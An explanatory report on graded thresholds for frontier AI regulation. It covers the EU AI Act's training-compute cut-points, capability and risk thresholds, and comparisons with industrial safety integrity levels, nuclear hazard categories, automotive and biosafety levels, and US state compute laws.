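# Graded capability thresholds for frontier AI: defining levels from a measurable proxy

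## The parts of a graded threshold

A graded threshold sorts AI models into a few levels by one measured quantity and attaches duties to each level. The quantity might be the amount of computation used to train a model, the length of task it can complete, or its score on a test. Governments and companies apply such thresholds mainly to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the frontier moves as models improve, so no model stays on it permanently. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate protection. The European Union has put a threshold into law.

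### The European rule, part by part

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose AI model as having "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the wording as it stood on 27 July 2026. A floating-point operation is one step of computer arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part; 10^25 is ten trillion trillion. Like other graded thresholds, the rule has six parts: a feared harm, a proxy, a cut-point, a measuring procedure, a decision rule and duties.

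The European Commission's *Recital 110*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, lists feared harms ranging from major accidents and disruption of critical sectors to help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. Nobody can measure such harms in a model before its release, but the lawmakers did commit to the view that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach.

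A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that people cannot measure. The EU's proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the count includes every activity meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Compute therefore stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for danger. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard depends on other models and sets no absolute level of danger.

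The cut-point, the value at which one level ends and the next begins, is 10^25 operations. There is also a lower cut-point at 10^23. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The two cut-points give three levels, though the guidelines are not binding and the Commission allows exceptions on both sides of the lower cut-point.

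| Training compute | Usual status | Main duties of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 | Outside the rules for general-purpose models | None under these rules |
| Above 10^23, up to 10^25 | General-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of the training content |
| Above 10^25 | General-purpose model, presumption of systemic risk | All of these, plus model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |

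A measuring procedure turns the idea of training compute into a number. Providers do the counting themselves, and may either track their hardware use or calculate the operations from the model's architecture. PPC Land's trade-press article *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* puts the permitted error at 30%. Within that margin, a provider that reports 0.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the cut-point, could have used anything from 0.63 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that extends above the cut-point.

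The decision rule sets what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The provider may include arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties no longer apply. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider gains little by arguing only to delay them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on criteria such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it has access to. The 10^25 compute threshold therefore determines whether the provider must show that a model poses no systemic risk or the Commission must find that it belongs with the most capable models.

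The last part is the set of duties, which are the reason for all the other parts. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. The European Commission has had powers to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. These include fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover and requests to withdraw a model from the market, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

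Much of this depends on testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models take the same test. The harness is the software, tools and compute budget that testers give a model during the test, and the same model may score quite differently in two harnesses. Developers report results in a system card, which accompanies a new model and describes the tests, the dangers they revealed and the safeguards in place. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions or strict limits on which employees can copy the model.

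### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The EU rule measures training compute. Koessler and colleagues describe compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for risk. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, but risk is what people ultimately care about.

A compute threshold, like the EU's, is a set amount of training compute. A capability threshold is a stated ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone will accept. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in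 a billion flight-hours. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points, but they don't fill in the numbers.

Both links in the chain are imprecise. The link from compute to capability rests on the observation that models have improved as developers used more compute to train them. Better algorithms weaken this link because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accepts that a compute threshold may miss small models with harmful capabilities and burden evaluators with many large models that have none.

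How much risk a capability poses depends on conditions outside the model: how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, whether they can get access, and how well society has prepared. A model with alarming knowledge of biology poses a greater risk as a free download than behind strict access controls, though a test of its knowledge would give the same result in both cases.

Aviation regulators can regulate risk directly because they have decades of failure data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. For frontier AI the record is thin, and the failures people fear most have no precedent. Koessler and colleagues therefore use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer inspection, capability thresholds to trigger extra safeguards, and risk thresholds mainly to help decide how high to set the capability thresholds.

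To set a capability threshold for biological weapons, for example, a regulator or company first decides how large an increase in the probability of mass casualties it would tolerate. Analysts then build a risk model that lays out the routes from an AI model's abilities to deaths and estimates how likely each step is. They use it to find the level of biological ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and that level becomes the capability threshold. The company then only has to compare a new AI model's test results with the threshold, rather than estimate the risk again at every release.

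The capability threshold still contains the uncertainty, though it is harder to see there. Koessler and colleagues concede that a complete risk model for a general-purpose technology is extremely difficult to build, and they want the estimates to inform the threshold without determining it. They still argue for making the estimates because companies that skip this step tend to ask whether an ability could lead to catastrophe without asking how likely that is. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, and they can unintentionally correspond to very different levels of risk for, say, hacking and persuasion.

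Capability thresholds have become the most common kind in company frameworks, and the Forum calls them an effective compromise. Its members write those frameworks, so their preference is weak evidence that the compromise is right for the public. A better argument is that capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is, and testers can measure them today. Company documents may label these thresholds differently. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, used "risk thresholds" for what this report defines as capability thresholds.

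### Why draw lines at all

Training compute, ability and risk all vary smoothly, and no model suddenly becomes dangerous when its training compute reaches 10^25 operations. Rule-makers still have several reasons to divide the scale into levels.

The most important reason to set thresholds is to commit developers in advance. A company with a finished model has strong incentives to argue that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, as Koessler and colleagues observe, and a threshold set beforehand makes that argument harder. Early thresholds also give developers time to prepare, since protection against the misuse of a model for weapons or serious cyberattacks can take a long time to build. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an "if-then" structure, in which the developer must have specified safeguards ready if a model reaches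 a given ability. This helps developers avoid paying for protection years too soon or putting it off until the danger has arrived.

Levels also help outsiders compare companies and check on them. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, cites British government guidance that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. A number such as 10^25 comes close to that standard, apart from measurement error, but many company thresholds do not. Pistillo reports the criticism that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons means in OpenAI's framework. A threshold described in words is hard for an auditor to apply unless someone also states which test result would count as crossing it. Companies also set their thresholds at different levels and define them in different terms.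 Pistillo notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice for these models asked for risk tiers on a fixed scale that would be comparable across signatories.

Another reason to use a few levels is that many safeguards come in steps. For example, a company either has an outside team test the model before release or it does not. Each level can require a set of measures suited to the danger, so a company can concentrate its effort on the models that need it. In the frameworks that the Forum surveyed, a model that crosses a capability threshold is then assessed on whether it is safe enough to release or train further with the stronger safeguards in place, so crossing a threshold need not lead to a ban.

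A single numerical threshold treats nearly equal models unequally. Suppose one model took 0.99 × 10^25 operations to train and another took 1.01 × 10^25. They differ by 2%, far less than the 30% error that the EU procedure tolerates, yet only the second model's provider faces the presumption of systemic risk. That provider also has the same duties as one that used a hundred times as many operations. More levels would make the jump at each line smaller, but there would be more lines to dispute, and they would be closer together, so measurement error could more easily put a model at the wrong level. The EU lets officials correct the result in individual cases, which gives up some of the certainty that made a number attractive.

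### Four tests of a proxy

There are four tests for judging a proxy, drawn mostly from the recitals of the AI Act and partly from the objections above. They apply equally to compute, task length and benchmark scores.

A proxy should *rise with the danger*. Under Recital 111, a proxy should be a "strong predictor" of a model's capabilities and the associated risk. Sorting models into levels requires only that more dangerous models generally have higher values; twice the compute need not mean twice the danger. A proxy can fail by missing a dangerous model or by flagging a harmless one. A false alarm leads to some unnecessary testing, whereas a miss may leave a dangerous model without safeguards. A first filter can tolerate many false alarms if closer inspection follows.

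The proxy should be *measurable in time*, before the decision that it governs. Compute meets this test well because training takes planning and developers set aside the computing capacity at the start, as lawmakers note in *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A developer can therefore know that a model will cross the threshold before the model exists. Capabilities can't be measured until there is a model to test, and Recital 111 concedes that people may understand their full range only after release. Actual harm is the most relevant measure, but it comes too late to inform the decision.

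The proxy should be *hard to manipulate*. The number usually comes from someone with an interest in the result, who might try to lower it without reducing the danger, or increase the danger without raising it. Koessler and colleagues list this among the objections to risk thresholds, which may reward artificially low risk estimates. A risk estimate combines many judgements, and an interested party can bias each one slightly. A count of operations leaves less room for this, though the choice of what to include still matters.

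Finally, it should *keep its meaning as technology changes*. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms produce the same ability from less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. As developers use more compute for training, a fixed threshold captures more models that no longer lead the field, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission cannot both raise and lower a single number, so it would have to choose between tracking a fixed level of ability and tracking the most advanced models.

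## How engineers turn a measured quantity into safety levels

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations changes meaning as algorithms improve. Engineers who protect chemical plants, railways and machinery use a steadier measure to grade their equipment, the probability that a protective system fails when someone needs it. They call the grades safety integrity levels, or SILs. The main international standard for SILs is IEC 61508. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the first edition in 1998 and 2000 and the second in 2010.

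### Four bands, each a factor of ten wide

In a chemical plant, for example, a control system keeps the pressure in a tank within limits. If the pressure still climbs too high, a separate protective system with a sensor, a small computer and a valve cuts off the inflow. Engineers use the term "demand" for each time the protective system has to act. Where demands occur no more than once a year, the standard grades the protective task, or safety function, by its average probability of failure on demand. For the tank, this is the chance that the valve stays open when it should close.

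| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Engineers find the level they need by working back from the accident. Suppose they expect the pressure to climb too high 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the company will tolerate a burst tank at most 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years. The highest failure probability they can allow is then

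0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002,

or one failure in 500 demands. This lies between 0.001 and 0.01, so the function needs level 2.

The tolerable rate in this example is a risk threshold, and the division turns it into a requirement that engineers can check on a piece of equipment. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies likewise use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds. The tank's engineers have the advantage of long records of how often control systems fail.

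The required level depends on the hazard, not on which valve the company buys. If the pressure climbed too high once a year, meeting the same tolerable rate would require a failure probability of 0.0002, which is level 3. If that happened once a century, a probability of 0.02, which is level 1, would be enough.

For functions that work continuously or face demands more than once a year, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. This rate is between 10^-6 and 10^-5 at level 1 and falls to between 10^-9 and 10^-8 at level 4. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, explains that the two scales differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours.

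Two scales with the same name are easy to confuse, and Redmill, a safety consultant, confuses them in a worked example. The equipment fails dangerously at a rate of 10^-2 per hour and the tolerable rate is 10^-9 per hour, so the protective system must reach 10^-7. Redmill assigns it level 2, which comes from the hourly table, but points the reader to the table for rare demands, where 10^-7 is a hundred times smaller than the lower edge of level 4.

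### From a failure rate to a level

The simplest protective system has a single channel, meaning one sensor, one computer and one valve. Many of its dangerous faults stay hidden. For example, a valve that has jammed open looks like a working valve until someone tries to close it. Technicians find these faults by testing the system at regular intervals.

Let λ be the rate of undetected dangerous failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. At a time t after a successful test, the probability that the device has failed is roughly λt. It climbs from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average is half of the final value:

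average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2

A device with 2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours and a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours) has an average failure probability of 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0088, which is level 2. With a monthly test (T = 730 hours), the probability is about 0.0007, which is level 3. The device is the same, and monthly testing only shortens how long a hidden fault can last.

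A buyer who looks only at the level can also misjudge whether a device is good enough. With yearly tests, this device is in level 2, as the tank requires. But the tank needs a failure probability of 0.002, and the device's is 0.0088, so the tank would burst about 0.0009 times a year, more than four times the tolerable rate. To reach 0.002, technicians would have to test the device every 2,000 hours, or about every 12 weeks. Because each level spans a factor of ten, a device can be in the required level and still miss the target used to set that requirement, so engineers need to keep the number as well as the level.

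The formula also holds only if every test finds every fault. Suppose the monthly test misses a tenth of the faults, which then stay hidden for the device's ten-year life. These faults contribute 0.1 × 0.000002 × 87,600 ÷ 2, or about 0.0088. Together with the faults that the test finds, the ten-year average is about 0.0094, which puts the device back in level 2 despite the monthly tests.

### Why the standard adds other limits

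A company can raise its calculated safety level by testing more often, by assuming that its tests are thorough, or by picking a lower failure rate from a data book. IEC 61508 sets the final level at the lowest of three results: the level from the calculated failure probability, the limit for architecture, and the limit for systematic faults.

Architecture here means the arrangement of channels. The standard requires a minimum amount of redundancy, which depends partly on the share of a device's failures that are harmless or that the device detects itself. A single valve may therefore stay at level 2 even if monthly tests reduce its calculated probability of failure to 0.0007.

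Redundancy helps a great deal if the devices fail independently. With two of the devices above, either of which can stop the inflow, the average probability that both have failed is (λT)² ÷ 3. With yearly tests, this is about 0.0001, compared with 0.0088 for one device. But if 5% of failures affect both devices at once, for example because one technician sets both sensors wrongly, the probability is about five times higher, at 0.0005. Redmill likewise cautions that engineers need a very strong argument for independence before they multiply the failure rate of a plant by that of its protective system.

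Redmill also describes a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56, which limits what engineers may claim for any single function, however reliable they think it is. Under these "claim limits", engineers cannot claim that one function reduces a catastrophic risk from "probable" to "improbable", so they must add a second.

The limit on systematic faults covers mistakes in specification and design. Engineers can count how often valves of a given type wear out, but software does not wear out. A programming mistake is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, so a calculation that adds up the random failure rates of parts cannot include it. Redmill therefore considers such calculations invalid for software.

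Testing the finished software takes too long to show that it meets the higher levels. If failures occur at a constant rate, testers need about 3/r failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the rate is below r failures per hour. The upper edge of level 1 on the hourly scale is 10^-5, which requires 300,000 hours, or 34 years. The upper edge of level 4 is 10^-8, which requires 34,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the test, provided that the copies face the same conditions as the system in service.

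The standard instead prescribes how developers must work. At level 1, according to Redmill, they need a standard quality system, a repeatable and documented process, thorough checking and an independent assessment, and each higher level adds rigour. In the 2010 scheme, every device has a rating for the quality of its design, and a safety function cannot have a higher level than its lowest-rated device. For software, the level sets how much care developers take in the hope of reaching a failure rate that nobody can measure. The recommended techniques are linked to that rate at best on average.

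The same difficulty applies to AI models. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a failure in one copy is evidence about all of them, and failure rates from worn parts don't help predict how often a model will fail.

### How people misuse the levels

Redmill's paper, an extended version of one from a February 2000 symposium, lists a dozen problems with safety integrity levels. Several come from confusing the level a system is meant to reach with the level it has reached. Redmill cites a warning by Hamilton and Rees about developers who assume a system is at level 3 because level 3 was required and they followed the process for it. Following the process produces evidence that an assessor must examine, and that evidence seldom proves that the failure rate is low enough. Suppliers make the reverse mistake when they estimate a failure rate, look up the matching level and claim it without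 having followed the required process.

Other suppliers attach the level to a product, as in "this is a SIL 3 pump". This is wrong because, in the tank example, the same valve with the same failure rate met different needs depending on how often the pressure rose and how often technicians tested the valve. Redmill would prefer suppliers to state how carefully they developed the product, who assessed it, how independent the assessors were, what the tests found, and how the product has performed in use. Engineers would still have to assess each new system that contains the product.

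People also apply one standard's rules under another. Someone told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". The speaker was talking about IEC 61508, but it was Defence Standard 00-56 that allowed engineers to combine lower-level components to reach a higher level, under strict conditions that included independence. IEC 61508 derives a level from the risk reduction required, whereas the defence standard used the severity of the accident and, for a second function, the failure probability of the first.

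A single level also leaves out properties that may matter more than the one it grades. An emergency communications link that fails often can still be useful if each failure is short, but the levels cover reliability but not how fast a system recovers. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed after a momentary loss of power during routine testing. Restarting and recalibrating it took about an hour, during which controllers had only an antiquated radio system to talk to pilots. Protective systems also create hazards. A fire system that wrongly releases a smothering agent into an occupied room endangers people who were safe, but most advice on the levels does not mention this.

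Timing is also a problem, because engineers choose the level, and so fix how much risk is tolerable, when they write the specification. British law requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but nobody can know how far that is until the designers have compared options and costs. Technology may also become cheaper later, making further reduction practicable. Redmill found no solution, because a level set later would fit the law better but would come too late to guide the design. AI developers face a similar choice, because a threshold set in advance binds them before they know which safeguards will be available.

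Redmill considers the levels only a convenient shorthand, because anyone who has done the safety analysis needed to derive a level already has the target failure rate and could use it directly. The paper does not propose abolishing them, however. It is an expert's catalogue of errors that does not count how often each occurs, and it dates from a time when there was little recorded use of the levels. Still, its concern has lasted in the profession. iESM's *Application Note 9*, guidance from an engineering safety handbook, repeats almost word for word the warning that people tend to use safety integrity "incorrectly and inappropriately".

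### Adding up radioactive materials

The US Department of Energy has a different problem with its nuclear facilities, which may hold many radioactive materials at once. A gram of one can be far more dangerous than a gram of another, so total weight would be a poor proxy. The department's standard DOE-STD-1027 solves this by giving each material its own threshold quantity. Analysts divide the amount of each material in the facility by its threshold and add the fractions:

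m₁ ÷ T₁ + m₂ ÷ T₂ + …

Here m is the amount present and T is the threshold quantity. If the sum reaches 1, the facility belongs in the category whose thresholds were used. Hazard category 3 has one set of thresholds, and hazard category 2 has a higher set. Unlike safety integrity levels, hazard categories are numbered from most to least serious, so category 1 is the most serious. It consists mainly of large reactors, and the department assigns it without using the sum.

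The following example uses invented round numbers for a building that holds two materials.

| Material | Amount held | Category 3 threshold | Fraction | Category 2 threshold | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 g | 10 g | 0.6 | 1,000 g | 0.006 |
| B | 300 g | 500 g | 0.6 | 20,000 g | 0.015 |
| Sum | | | 1.2 | | 0.021 |

The building is in category 3, since 1.2 is above 1 and 0.021 is far below it. With only one of the two materials, the building would be below category 3. If the operator moved 3 g of material A elsewhere, the sum would drop to 0.9 and the building would no longer be in category 3.

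Adding the fractions makes sense because each threshold is roughly the amount whose release would give a person at a set distance the same dose of radiation. In these terms, 6 g of material A represents 60% of that dose and 300 g of material B another 60%. An operator can also weigh the material before anything goes wrong, and the obvious way to lower the sum is to remove material, which also lowers the danger. The amount is less useful for judging how easily the material could escape. Fine powder spreads much further than the same weight of metal in a sealed capsule, so analysts also have to consider the material's form.

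### Levels that combine several judgements

Carmakers grade hazards without a measured quantity. ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles adapted from IEC 61508, has four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D, and a class called QM for hazards that need only ordinary quality management. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter), and controllability (how likely a typical driver is to prevent the harm).

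Severity runs from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control. (Each scale also has a zero, for hazards that need no level.) The standard has a table that gives the level for each combination, and the level depends only on the sum of the three ratings. A sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Losing the brakes on all four wheels has the highest rating on every scale, so it gets D. Losing only the rear brakes is less dangerous and gets C. Headlights usually get B and tail lights A.

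The scheme accounts for circumstances that a single measurement would miss, such as whether the driver can still steer onto the verge. However, the ratings are matters of opinion. If one engineer rates the exposure to a hazard as 3 and a colleague rates it as 4, the first engineer's level is one lower, and they cannot settle the disagreement by measurement. The table also gives a step in severity the same weight as a step in exposure.

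An earlier British guideline for vehicle software, which the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association published in 1994, used only controllability. Redmill explains that the outcome of a crash was too speculative to grade, but engineers could predict whether the occupants would keep control of the vehicle. The levels ran from 0 for "nuisance only" to 4 for "uncontrollable". The guideline described acceptable failure rates in words such as "remote" and "extremely improbable" because nobody could measure such low rates in software with confidence.

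Laboratories that handle microbes use four biosafety levels, for which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes guidance. Each level combines working practices, protective equipment and building features. Level 1 is a basic teaching laboratory. At level 4, which is for pathogens such as Ebola virus, staff work in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. Biologists choose the level by weighing, without a formula, how the microbe spreads, how severe the disease is, whether a vaccine or treatment exists and what they plan to do with it.

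The planned work can change the biosafety level a microbe requires. US guidelines place HIV in Risk Group 3 of 4, a grade for the microbe itself that stays the same whatever the work. Hospital laboratories routinely test patients' blood for HIV at biosafety level 2, but growing large quantities of the virus calls for level 3.

### Grading a danger and grading a protection

Among these schemes, nuclear hazard categories, microbial risk groups and hurricane categories grade a danger, while safety integrity levels and biosafety levels grade the protection against one. Automotive levels start as grades of danger, but engineers pass them on to brakes, sensors and software as development requirements, and suppliers advertise parts as "ASIL D". As a result, the same letter refers to a hazard in one document and to a product in another.

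New safeguards should change one kind of level but not the other. If the operator of a nuclear facility installs better air filters, the building still holds the same amount of radioactive material, so it stays in its category, but its rating should improve under a scheme that grades protection. A single scale for both could make a dangerous facility with good safeguards look harmless, and inspectors might then relax the rules that keep those safeguards in place.

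AI developers use scales of both danger and protection. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) grades danger by identifying capability levels for frontier models without additional mitigations, much as an inventory of radioactive material does not account for filters. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has a five-level security scale that grades how well a developer can protect its models from theft. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that put both companies at or just below level 3. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the claim. Even if the claim is correct, level 3 could be ample for one model and far too low for another. Judging whether it is enough also requires a danger level for the model and a rule that links the two scales.

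### A proposal for AI hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal that names no author, argues that AI has no common way to identify when a model becomes dangerous and no agreed safeguards for each level of risk, so a few developers write their own rules. It would have the federal government set AI hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires. The standards institute NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would do this together. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, with a plan for putting them into practice.

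The proposal also calls for placing teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk. This would address Redmill's complaint that people claim a safety level because they followed a process, without an independent check of the result.

The proposal models its scale on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the CDC's biosafety levels. The hazard categories grade danger, while the biosafety levels grade protection. The agencies can use both approaches if they keep one scale for what a model could do and another for the safeguards around it. The proposal does not specify what the agencies should measure to place a model on the first scale, and the nuclear method is hard to copy here. If a model has reached 60% of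 a threshold for hacking and 60% of one for biological weapons, the percentages cannot be added, because the two dangers have no shared unit like the radiation dose. The agencies could grade each danger separately and apply the safeguards for the highest level, which avoids the sum but still requires a measurement for each danger.

A model's test results would be a less stable measure than a weight of plutonium, because they depend on the model's harness and better tools can raise them after testing ends. The proposal would have the agencies check the levels against real incidents. This could show whether models with higher levels cause more incidents, but it would help least at the top of the scale, where the aim is to have none.

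## Training compute as the measured quantity

Unlike a test result, training compute doesn't change with the tools that testers give a model, and in that respect is more like a weight of plutonium. Developers can also calculate it before training starts from a few numbers they already know. The EU, California and New York all use it in their laws.

### Estimating the number

A language model learns from text that developers have cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them so that the model predicts the next token better. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4. The total is therefore

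C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this approximation for large models that use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of them for each token, and P then has to be the number in use, or the estimate comes out too high.

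Meta's Llama 3 family has a model on each side of the EU's cut-point of 10^25. One has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24.

The other has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

The Austrian regulator RTR also puts the larger model at about 3.8 × 10^25, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The 30% error that the Commission tolerates would raise the smaller figure to at most 8.2 × 10^24 and lower the larger one to 2.7 × 10^25, so the smaller model would stay below the 10^25 threshold and the larger one above it.

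A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 16,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 operations in 18 days and finish training the 405-billion-parameter model in about 70.

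Training compute depends on both a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on, so a smaller model can use more compute than a larger one. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters is trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. In another, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Only the smaller model exceeds the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

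### What the laws attach to each number

The Commission chose a threshold of 10^23 operations because developers typically use about that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Its working paper had suggested 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the number after deciding that its examples below 10^23 were unrepresentative, since academic and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the rules if it has only one use. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech.

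A provider's duty to notify the European Commission that a model meets the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations can begin before training. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run, which builds a model's general abilities. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep counting, because any further training it does on the same model adds to the total, even after release.

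American policymakers set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. President Biden used it in his executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later rescinded, and California adopted it in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It adds duties for "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

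Developers that meet only the compute condition must publish a high-level transparency report. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the California Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state requires them to disclose whether and how they manage these risks, but does not tell them how to do it. Legislators first set the revenue line at $100 million and raised it in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly's *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025). Revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do, but it does indicate which companies can afford to comply.

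New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a 10^26 threshold. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours (Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Toward a Federal Framework*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois.

### Rebuttals and modified models

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as an argument, because it holds that a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must manage. The EU's levels therefore grade a model's danger without counting its safeguards, as the nuclear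 hazard categories do for facilities. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the provider must still notify it again if the facts change substantially.

When another company modifies a released model, for example by training it further on medical texts, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal cut-point instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for others. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too.

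The Commission made this threshold relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Further training on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 operations for the 70-billion-parameter model and 2.4 × 10^21 for the larger one. Under a single absolute threshold, the same modification could have counted on the larger model but not on the smaller one. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be large enough to meet the relative threshold.

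### Proposals with more tiers

Some researchers want compute thresholds that stop training instead of triggering reports. In 2025, the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require developers to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 for monitoring. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, because such advances would weaken the limits.

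Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed five risk tiers for AI systems in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines the lower tiers by how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is, and uses compute only for the top tier. Governments would prohibit systems that took more than 10^27 operations to train, or that perform more than 10^20 operations per second when in use, until an international agreement lifted the cap.

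| Training compute above | Law or proposal | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft | Declaration and monitoring |
| 10^23 | EU | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft | Ban |
| 10^25 | EU | Presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 | California, New York | Disclosure, with further duties for large developers in California |
| 10^27 | Aguirre | Ban until governments lift the cap |

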